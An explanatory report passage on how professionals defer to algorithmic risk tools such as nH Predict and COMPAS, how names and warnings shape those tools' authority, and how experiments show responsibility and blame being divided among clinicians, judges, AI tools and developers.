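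A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleges that the company used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off payment, and that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the estimates. If that is true, employees who overrode an estimate risked far more than having to write an explanation, and they could learn little from the word "guide" about the choice they faced. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

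There is no reliable override rate for nH Predict. The lawsuit instead cites appeals, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients who received denials appealed, and that more than 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed.

The appeals provide very little information about the other 998 people. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the tool's overall error rate could be far below 90%. But the patients who didn't appeal did not necessarily accept the result as correct. Many would have been old, ill and unable to wait for a ruling. A step that people can reverse in principle may still settle almost every case if reversing it is slow or difficult for the person it affects.

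### Why 95% agreement proves little

Suppose professionals agree with a tool in 95 of 100 cases, which could be the rate for VioGén or roughly the rate for ICE's detention recommendations. Some or all of that agreement may not be deference.

Now suppose that without seeing the tool's output they would have agreed with it in only 80 cases and decided differently in the other 20. With the tool, they decide differently in only 5, so at least 15 of the 20 disagreements have disappeared. The number could be higher, because seeing the output might also have turned some people against a choice they would otherwise have made.

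Whether losing those 15 disagreements is harmful depends on who was right. If the tool was right in 12 of them and the professionals in 3, following it improved 12 decisions and spoiled 3, a net gain of 9 correct decisions. If the tool was right in only 3, there is a net loss of 9, even though the agreement rate is still 95%.

For bail or cancer screening, researchers may eventually be able to tell who was right by tracking what happened to people. This is harder with ICE detention. If the agency detains someone who would have appeared at every hearing, nobody sees the mistake, as also happens when a judge sets money bail needlessly. People can also disagree about how much risk justifies detention, and no record of outcomes would settle that.

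The 80 is missing from all of these cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment that could provide that number for a real court. In randomly selected cases, a judge received risk scores and a recommendation about release, and the judge decided the other cases without them.

An agency can run a cheaper test by asking staff to record a provisional decision before they see the output. If ICE officers then changed "release" to "detain" far more often than the reverse, the agency would have evidence that the output influenced them toward detention, which it cannot learn from its 3.5% override rate.

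## How names and warnings affect the authority of a tool

A test like that could show that ICE officers defer to the tool, but not why. Some officers may believe the software predicts absconding better than they can, while others may doubt its predictions but follow them anyway because the agency expects them to.

The psychologists French and Raven called these two kinds of influence **expert power** and **legitimate power**. Expert power comes from presumed competence, as when a patient takes a drug because a specialist suggested it. Legitimate power comes from an office or rule that people accept, as when a driver obeys a traffic officer who knows the roads no better than the driver does. In Kentucky, a statute backed the recommendation, so a judge had a reason to follow it even with little confidence in the risk score. Publishing a tool's error rate should weaken its expert power, but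 staff who follow the tool to satisfy a manager might keep following it.

A tool's name and the warnings attached to it affect its perceived authority, which is separate from its accuracy and from its power to decide. Software with a poor record still has expert power if its users think the record is good. Software that rejects loan applications automatically has the power to decide even if every employee thinks it is useless.

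### Uninformative advice from different advisers

In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) studied perceived authority by giving people advice that contained no information. Their participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They estimated numbers between 0 and 100, such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles, or how many people in a hundred would find one painting more creative than another. After each estimate, they saw a suggested number and could revise their answer. The suggestion was always the participant's own estimate plus or minus a random amount between 6 and 9.

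Hou and Jung measured influence as

(final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer)

Someone who starts at 50, sees a suggestion of 58 and moves to 54 has an influence score of 0.5. Two experiments used the same procedure but changed the names, pictures and descriptions of the advisers.

| | Human adviser | Algorithmic adviser | Influence of human | Influence of algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
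| Experiment 1 (47 people) | Another worker, who outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | An AI that outscored most participants in an earlier experiment | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Experiment 2 (36 people) | A group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity | An algorithm that combines several workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 |

People preferred the AI to a fellow worker, but preferred experts to an algorithm built from workers' answers. Both differences were statistically significant but small in practice. The suggestions were about 7.5 points away on average, so a gap of 0.12 means people moved about one point further on a 100-point scale.

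Participants also rated each adviser's expert power on a scale from 3 to 21. The AI scored 15.4 and the worker 12.4, while the experts scored 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2. After Hou and Jung controlled for these ratings, whether the adviser was human no longer made a detectable difference. This suggests that presumed competence explains the preference. But participants gave the ratings after answering the questions, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed it. Ratings of legitimate power differed in the same direction, by 1.4 to 1.7 points, even though none of the advisers held any office, so a generally good impression may have raised all the ratings.

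The third experiment, with 129 people, compared six advisers. The expert group had an influence of 0.69, the worker 0.41 and a "person" picked at random 0.44. The machines were closer together, with the AI at 0.61, a "computer" at 0.56 and the algorithm at 0.51, and these differences could be due to chance. Comparing only the AI with the worker would suggest that people prefer machines, while comparing only the algorithm with the experts would suggest the opposite. Hou and Jung noticed a similar pattern in earlier research. Studies in which people preferred human advice had usually presented the human as a physician or another expert, while those in which people preferred an algorithm had usually presented the human as another participant.

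These experiments varied more than names. "Years of experience" is information about competence, so anyone who believes it has good reason to give the advice more weight. The comparison of the three machines comes closest to testing a name alone, and it showed no reliable difference.

Hou and Jung also excluded more than half of the people they recruited for each experiment, many for failing attention checks and others because their answers moved well past the suggestion or well away from it. They set these rules in advance, but the rules could have removed some of the people who reacted most strongly against the advice.

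### "AI", "algorithm" or "statistical model"

A name can also affect how fair and interpretable an assessment seems. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed online participants profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of the risk of default. They attributed the assessments either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. Participants rated the same assessments as less accurate, less fair and less interpretable when they were attributed to the model.

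The gap appeared as soon as participants saw one mistake, and it widened when the mistakes were biased against women. People rated a biased analyst about as favorably as an unbiased model. This result seems to conflict with Hou and Jung's first experiment, in which people preferred the AI. One likely reason is that "analyst" suggests a trained professional, while the human in that experiment was a fellow crowdworker. The Toronto experiment also measured opinions about assessments, and people can dislike an assessment and still act on it.

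In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) compared names for software. They recruited lay people, mostly from the United Kingdom, through the research platform Prolific. In their first study, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten names, with no description of the software. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 for competence on a scale from 1 to 5, and "decision support system" averaged 3.45. The choice of name accounted for 18% of the variation in these ratings.

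"Decision support system" is the only one of the ten names that is also a role label, since it implies that someone else decides. Its low score may not mean that a supporting role makes a tool sound less capable. Participants also found the phrase less familiar than "artificial intelligence", and "sophisticated statistical model", which doesn't imply a supporting role, scored just as low.

In the second study, 622 people answered questions about an employee called Chris. In one version of the story, software assigned Chris a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated Chris's performance from recorded customer calls. In both versions, the software decided without human intervention. The table shows competence ratings from the first study and trust ratings from the second, on a scale from 1 to 7.

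| Name | Competence | Trust to assign work | Trust to evaluate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 4.10 | 5.28 | 2.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 4.94 | 2.48 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 5.14 | 3.04 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 4.73 | 3.06 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 4.86 | 2.77 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 4.60 | 3.67 |
| Human manager | | 5.38 | 4.61 |

When software was used to evaluate a person, people trusted it about one standard deviation more if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" than if it was called "artificial intelligence". When the software only assigned work, they trusted it least under the name "sophisticated statistical model". The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was twice as high for assigning work as for evaluating a person.

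When a tool's name sounded more competent, people tended to trust the tool more to assign work but less to evaluate it. This could be a coincidence, since there were only six names and different people rated competence and trust. If the pattern is real, giving a tool a more capable-sounding name could make people trust it less to evaluate their work.

Langer and colleagues asked participants whether the software could outperform a person at thirteen tasks, including diagnosing disease and predicting reoffending. The software's name made no significant difference to their answers. Neither study gave participants advice to follow, so the results show attitudes toward the software, not whether people would defer to it.

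In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs and behavior. They showed American adults without AI expertise a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A comparison group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Only the companion video raised these ratings.

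In a follow-up, 604 participants also used a language model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So the way people think of a system can affect how critically they read its output. But the video explained how language models generate text, which is much more information than a name gives. The experiment also measured beliefs about minds and did not compare an adviser with a decision-maker.

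### What Wisconsin judges must read with a risk score

An institution can also try to reduce a tool's authority with a warning. Warning that the output may be wrong is meant to weaken the tool's expert power, while stating that the output is only advisory is meant to weaken its legitimate power, because users learn that no rule obliges them to follow it. Wisconsin requires that judges receive a notice containing both kinds of warning.

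The requirement comes from the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and he scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The report also carried a note that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores, and the judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentences added up to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

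In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may consider the score as one factor among many. It may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

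Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits in writing. The notice should also caution judges that:

- the company treats the tool as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
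- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, no one has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The cautions do not indicate how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders, and then sees an 8, cannot tell whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The court wanted the notice to change as new evidence appeared, so later versions could be more precise.

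The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender would be safe in the community, but not to determine whether the offender goes to prison. These questions overlap, because an offender judged unsafe will probably go to prison.

Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. Judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. She worried that readers might miss the difference because the majority had sometimes used the two words interchangeably.

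It is hard to check which of the two a judge has done. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well have been right, but people can be sincerely mistaken about what influenced them, and nobody saw the sentence the judge would have given without the score.

Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss COMPAS's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had understood the warnings. She also complained that her own court did not understand COMPAS well and had refused to hear from the company that made it.

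The justices expected the cautions to help judges give the scores the right weight. Loomis's case was not a test of this, because his judge had seen the note about limits but none of the cautions. The ruling might have increased the scores' legitimate power, since a judge who considers them can now cite the state's highest court.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a common warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

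Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The title overstates the certainty of this result. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have reduced the share of changed diagnoses to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%. The students also gave the advice little weight to begin with, so there was little deference for the warning to reduce. A warning might have a larger effect on people who follow a tool most of the time.

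*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice and check false AI output. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. The paper separates skepticism, verification and reliance, because someone may suspect an answer and still not check it, or check it and miss the mistake.

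The review's remark that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior" is about one experiment, by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), not a result calculated across studies. In that experiment, 400 online participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities with advice from a language model. The researchers tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, so behavior did change, but participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

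In a study by Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their trust in AI generally but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had generated.

A warning can do harm if it makes people more suspicious of all of a tool's outputs, right or wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If a warning lowers both rates by 10 percentage points, people reject 2 more of the 20 wrong outputs but also 8 more of the 80 right ones. Unless they can usually find the right answer themselves, they will make more mistakes with the warning.

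More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more of an AI system's errors, across three different tasks, when told where it tends to fail. Citing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Most of Wisconsin's cautions are too general because they give a judge reasons to doubt COMPAS but don't help the judge recognize which defendants it has misjudged.

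These experiments all tested warnings that an output might be wrong, not statements that it was only advisory, such as UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as a "guide". Such a statement might matter more where staff follow a tool because they think they must.

There is little evidence on how practicing professionals respond to warnings. The students in the diagnosis experiment were still in training, and most of the other participants were lay people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that provides some indirect evidence. After completing a 20-hour course on AI, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions some of them received. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those assigned to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.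 The course should have taught them far more about AI's mistakes than a one-line warning could, but it did not fully protect them. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

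## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

An institution may describe an output as advisory so that staff will think for themselves. It may also do so to make clear that whoever acts on the output is responsible for the result. UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide, and the Home Office says that a person remains responsible for every decision made with IPIC. Whether such statements are true depends on what "responsible" means.

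### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a doctor sees that a patient has a 12% risk of infection and sends the patient home, where the patient becomes seriously ill. Someone who calls the doctor responsible could mean any of the following:

- Duty: it was the doctor's job to decide whether to admit the patient.
- Answerability: the doctor should explain why the patient went home.
- Causation: the patient became so ill because the doctor sent them home.
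- Blame: the doctor acted badly and deserves criticism.
- Liability: the doctor, or the doctor's employer, has to compensate the patient.

A doctor may cause harm through a sensible decision without deserving blame, and a hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. The attributability that Zeiser wants to protect differs from all five, because a decision can express a doctor's values whether or not it harms anyone.

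Felt responsibility is how far professionals regard an outcome as their own doing, and attributed responsibility is how far other people hold the professional, the tool or its maker responsible. A doctor may feel terrible about a death that nobody blames them for, or feel no guilt and still lose a lawsuit. Felt responsibility probably matters most before anything goes wrong, because it could affect how carefully someone checks an output. Attributed responsibility affects who pays or loses a job afterwards.

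### One option or several

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how people feel when a tool narrows their choices. Their 274 participants, who were not necessarily familiar with drones, watched ten 40-second videos in which an autonomous delivery drone got into trouble and they had to take over. The screen listed six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or grayed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. In the last video the drone crashed whatever they did, so everyone experienced at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility.

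Participants with only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. The other three groups did not differ detectably in how responsible they felt, so a choice between two actions was apparently enough to make people feel responsible.

Participants in the group with one action were in much the same position as someone who can approve a tool's recommendation or do nothing. They could reject the action, but that would not have saved the drone, and they rejected it in only about 3% of decisions.

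Participants felt less responsible themselves but did not hold the developer more responsible. The results for the AI are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible participants thought it was, while the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one action and the group with six.

In the last video, people with six options had no more control over the crash than people with one, because every action led to it. They may have felt more responsible only because they seemed to have a choice. (Participants answered the questions after all ten flights, so some may have been thinking of earlier ones, where their choice did matter.) If the appearance of a choice is enough, a designer could make operators feel responsible by adding useless options. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

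Their results also suggest that safety and felt responsibility can conflict. In the first nine flights, the group limited to one action made better decisions than the others, but this was also the restriction that made people feel less responsible. Limiting people to two or four actions brought no detectable improvement over allowing six.

The experiment varied which actions were available, but it did not test the effect of labeling the same actions as advice for one group and as a decision for another.

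### Managers with an adviser to blame

A rule about who has to explain a mistake can also change how responsible people feel. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. An adviser, described as a marketing expert or an AI, suggested a deliberately poor forecast, which the managers could adjust. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters. But in half of the groups, managers who left the suggestion unchanged were exempt, so they could let the adviser take the blame.

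Managers who could avoid the burden this way felt less responsible for the forecast, whether the adviser was a person or an AI. The result is more striking because the burden was trivial compared with losing a job or a reputation.

| Adviser | Average adjustment when managers had to justify any large miss | Average adjustment when following the advice excused them |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
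| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Managers who could shift the blame stayed closer to the bad advice when it came from the human expert. When it came from the AI, they felt less responsible but did not, on average, stay closer to it. People can therefore feel less responsible without deferring more to advice. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expected their superiors to find a human scapegoat more convincing. But the difference between the two advisers just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the smallest group had only 23 managers.

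Other experiments seem to show the opposite, with managers feeling more responsible when they work with AI. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, an article from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. Managers took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. This difference disappeared when the decision raised no ethical problem. The university's *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability* reports a similar result from Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński's research on marketing. Managers who worked directly with AI felt more responsible than those who worked with human teams, and were less willing to make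 ethically questionable decisions.

These findings are compatible with the idea that advice makes people feel less responsible, because the Polish experiments compared AI with human advisers, not with having no adviser. Suppose a manager would rate their own responsibility at 9 out of 10 when deciding alone, 8 with advice from an AI and 6 with advice from colleagues. AI advice would then reduce felt responsibility compared with having no adviser, but increase it compared with advice from colleagues. The type of adviser made no difference to felt responsibility in Aschauer and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the sales forecasts it used raised no ethical problem.

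People may choose an adviser partly because it can share responsibility. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, 806 people considered medical and financial advice. They saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and this contributed to their preference for humans.

How responsible people feel also depends on the outcome. *How Leaders' Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* (Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who followed algorithmic advice claimed more responsibility for successes and shifted the blame for failures. A survey taken after a crash may therefore be a poor measure of how responsible an operator felt before it.

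The influence can also run the other way. *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions* (2022) reports that managers who felt highly responsible for a decision were less likely to accept recommendations in general. Staff who feel more responsible may therefore override recommendations more often than staff in other offices who use the same software.

### What clinicians expect

In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. One imagined a psychiatrist who trusts the machine and whose patient then dies by suicide. The physician concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault", because the doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

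Others worried about cases where their own assessment conflicted with the tool's. A psychiatrist might talk to a patient whom the software has flagged as suicidal and judge the patient safe, but if the psychiatrist is wrong, the flag will be in the record.

These interviews are evidence of the blame clinicians expect, which is different from how responsible they feel. A psychiatrist could expect to lose a lawsuit over a suicide and still believe the software made the real mistake. Expected blame may still affect decisions, as it seems to have done for judges in Kentucky.

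### Whom other people hold responsible

In most experiments on attributed responsibility, lay people judge an invented professional. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two such experiments about bail, each with about 200 Americans. Participants read eight short cases based on real defendants in Florida, four involving an AI and four a human. In one experiment, the AI or human advised a judge, who always followed the advice. In the other, the AI or human made the decision. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements about different kinds of responsibility, such as "The AI program should justify its advice."

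In both experiments, people assigned more duty to humans than to AI. They were more inclined to say that it was the human's task to protect the defendant's rights or prevent another crime, and that the human had the authority and skills to do so. These differences were statistically significant, but some were only about 0.2 points. Ratings of causation, blame and liability did not detectably differ between humans and AI. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings of all, so the similarity does not mean that people strongly blamed the AI.

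Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, whether human or AI, should justify what it had done. That could be a problem for a professional whose tool gives no reasons. A judge who follows such a tool can explain why they trusted it, but not why it recommended detention in a particular case.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether people blame a tool less when it advises than when it decides. The role changed between experiments, and the main analysis compared humans with AI within each one. In the experiment about advisers, participants answered questions only about the adviser, so the results can't show whether the advice reduced the blame on the judge.

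In *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, participants read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and health care. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and the reduction was about as large as with a human adviser. They did so even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields.

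According to the university's summary of Gaczek and Leszczyński's results, people blamed managers who had relied directly on an AI's recommendation more heavily than managers who had relied on a human team that used AI. This suggests that relying on a human team reduces a manager's blame more than relying on an AI does, though an AI adviser might still reduce it compared with deciding alone.

### An assistant that people call a tool

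A company might present its AI as a mere tool to keep responsibility with the user. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested whether people who see an AI this way still hold it responsible. Their 746 participants read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant gave information by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and was either active or inactive. Only some of the stories ended in a crash. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

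When the story ended in a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive. They rated the assistant 47 points more responsible, but still 68 points below the driver. When the driver avoided a crash, the active assistant got about as much credit as the driver. Participants saw the assistant as a tool throughout, so people can hold something responsible even when they see it as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no detectable difference.

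In a follow-up, 194 people read about a crash in a car with a similar warning system that was not described as AI. They did not rate this system as more responsible when it was active. The AI label therefore seems to matter. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with mechanical tools.

Their evidence is stronger for the assistant than for the driver. The driver's rating also fell in the follow-up, by 17 points, when the ordinary warning system was active. That fall was not significant in the main statistical model, but 17 points is not very far from 28. Perhaps any active warning system makes people a little more lenient toward the driver, and calling it AI mainly gives them something else to hold responsible. The AI and ordinary systems were also compared across two experiments, so other differences between the participants could have contributed.

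People can give more credit or blame to a tool without taking the same amount away from its user. When there was no crash, the active assistant's rating was 137 points higher than the inactive one's, but the driver's rating was only 43 points lower with the active assistant. This makes it less surprising that Faas and colleagues' participants could feel less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

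### Following or rejecting an AI in front of mock jurors

Researchers have studied legal liability by asking people to imagine deciding a malpractice case. Such cases seldom reach a jury because the parties usually settle, but what a jury would probably decide affects the terms.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, varied what an AI recommended and whether the physician accepted it. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as high. The physician then gave one of the two doses, and it harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that choice, so a higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

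Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added lay people and physicians from Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The first results column comes from the original experiment and the others from the repetition.

| Dose given | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
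|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A physician who rejects a recommendation for the standard dose also gives an unusual treatment, so comparing "accept" with "reject" mixes two things together. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose separates them. In the 2020 results, having the AI's support raised the rating of a physician who gave the standard dose by

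5.77 − 4.55 = 1.22

It raised the rating of a physician who gave the nonstandard dose by the same amount:

5.09 − 3.87 = 1.22

Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised participants' ratings by only 0.68 points, whether or not the AI supported it. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following unusual advice, because courts traditionally favor standard care. The participants cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI than about whether the care was standard.

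The replication found the same general pattern among Americans, but the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third as much as before. People may have become less impressed by AI. The decline could also be due entirely to changes in the study, because the question was worded differently and the later participants were explicitly told to imagine a lawsuit.

The German physicians were more lenient than the lay people. For them, the AI's support made a clear difference, of 0.76 points, only when a colleague gave the nonstandard dose. The support may have served as a justification for doing something unusual. The size of this effect is uncertain because the 248 physicians were spread over four versions of the story. They were also judging someone else, so their answers are evidence of how they attribute responsibility, not how they would feel after harming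 a patient.

Hindsight might explain part of the AI's influence. Participants always learned that the dose had harmed the patient. If the physician had rejected the AI's advice, participants could easily conclude that following it would have prevented the harm. Neither experiment included a physician without an AI, so the experiments can't show whether introducing such tools in hospitals increases or reduces doctors' liability.

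### A missed brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 lay people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

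In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Participants were thus considerably more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI disagreed with the radiologist, and only slightly less likely, if at all, when it agreed.

The AI in this case gave only an assessment, but participants still held the disagreement against the radiologist. A hospital that had its AI report findings instead of recommendations to preserve its doctors' independence would not necessarily protect them from liability.

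When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to about a third. Perhaps participants realized that even a good system misses some bleeds, or thought it reasonable to trust a negative result that was usually correct. Warnings about AI mistakes have had mixed effects on the people who use the tools, but specific error rates may have more influence on those who judge the users afterwards.

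Whether the radiologist had looked at the scan before seeing the AI's output also affected how people judged the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 people considered a similar missed bleed. In every version, the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked once before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

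The AI's output, its label and the radiologist's conclusion were the same in both versions. The second look may have convinced participants that the radiologist had taken the flag seriously, or they may have respected the extra effort. Reading every scan twice takes time, and a hospital would have to weigh that against the lower risk of liability.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The review points out that a clinician could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

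### Whether "advice" keeps responsibility with the professional

The claim that calling an output a recommendation leaves responsibility with a human is strongest when responsibility means duty. People in Lima and colleagues' experiments saw tasks and authority as belonging more to humans than to AI, even when the AI made the decision. An institution can also assign duties directly, as when a hospital tells its doctors that they must decide whom to admit.

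The claim is at most half true of blame. The professional usually keeps a large share, but other people may assign some of it to an AI that only advised. The professional's share also depends on whether they followed the output. The mock jurors judged physicians more harshly for a mistake that went against an AI's output than for the same mistake when the output supported it.

This gives professionals a reason to defer that is unrelated to the quality of the output, and calling the output "advice" does not remove that reason. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a flag is a false alarm may still order another scan, which costs money and may frighten the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, told Penn State that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI.

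These experiments leave a large gap on liability because participants were asked only about the physician. They could not assign part of the compensation to the hospital that bought the tool or the company that made it. Participants who judged the physician harshly may therefore have thought that the company should pay too.

None of the experiments changed only the role label. To test its effect directly, researchers would show people the same output and the same harm, give the professional the same power to override the output, and call the output an assessment in one version and a recommendation in another. They would ask separately how responsible the professional, the employer and the developer are. We know that responsibility can shift when people work with AI, but without such a test we don't know whether the label contributes to the shift.

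### Blame without control

A professional may also still be blamed after losing most of their control. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnographic research, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when the whole system fails. This can happen by accident or by design.

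Elish developed the idea by studying well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She is wary of reassurances that there is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the system does before it takes effect. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* summarizes her concern that the phrase suggests human judgment can always prevail, when in practice people and machines share control in more complicated ways, which makes it harder to say who is accountable.

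To be a moral crumple zone, a person must have had little control over the outcome, and others must blame them as if they had had much more. The mock jurors blamed the radiologist, but the radiologist was free to disagree with the AI and had done so. Faas and colleagues took away nearly all control from one group but did not ask outsiders whom they blamed. Neither experiment tests both conditions together. Elish's cases suggest that the idea describes some real accidents, though a set of well-known accidents can't show how common the problem is.

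Physicians may come close to this position even when they are free to reject a recommendation. Shefali Patil, a management professor quoted by Medical Economics, argues that AI is shifting liability onto physicians because they must interpret technology that its own creators can't fully explain. A doctor who can override a tool but can't tell when it is wrong has only limited control over the result.

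However, blame does not always fall on the person closest to the decision. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the patients' families sued the company, not the employees who allegedly had to follow the algorithm's estimates. Kentucky's legislature may also have taken some of the blame for judges' decisions. An organization is probably more likely to be blamed when it is visible and its influence over the decision is on record.

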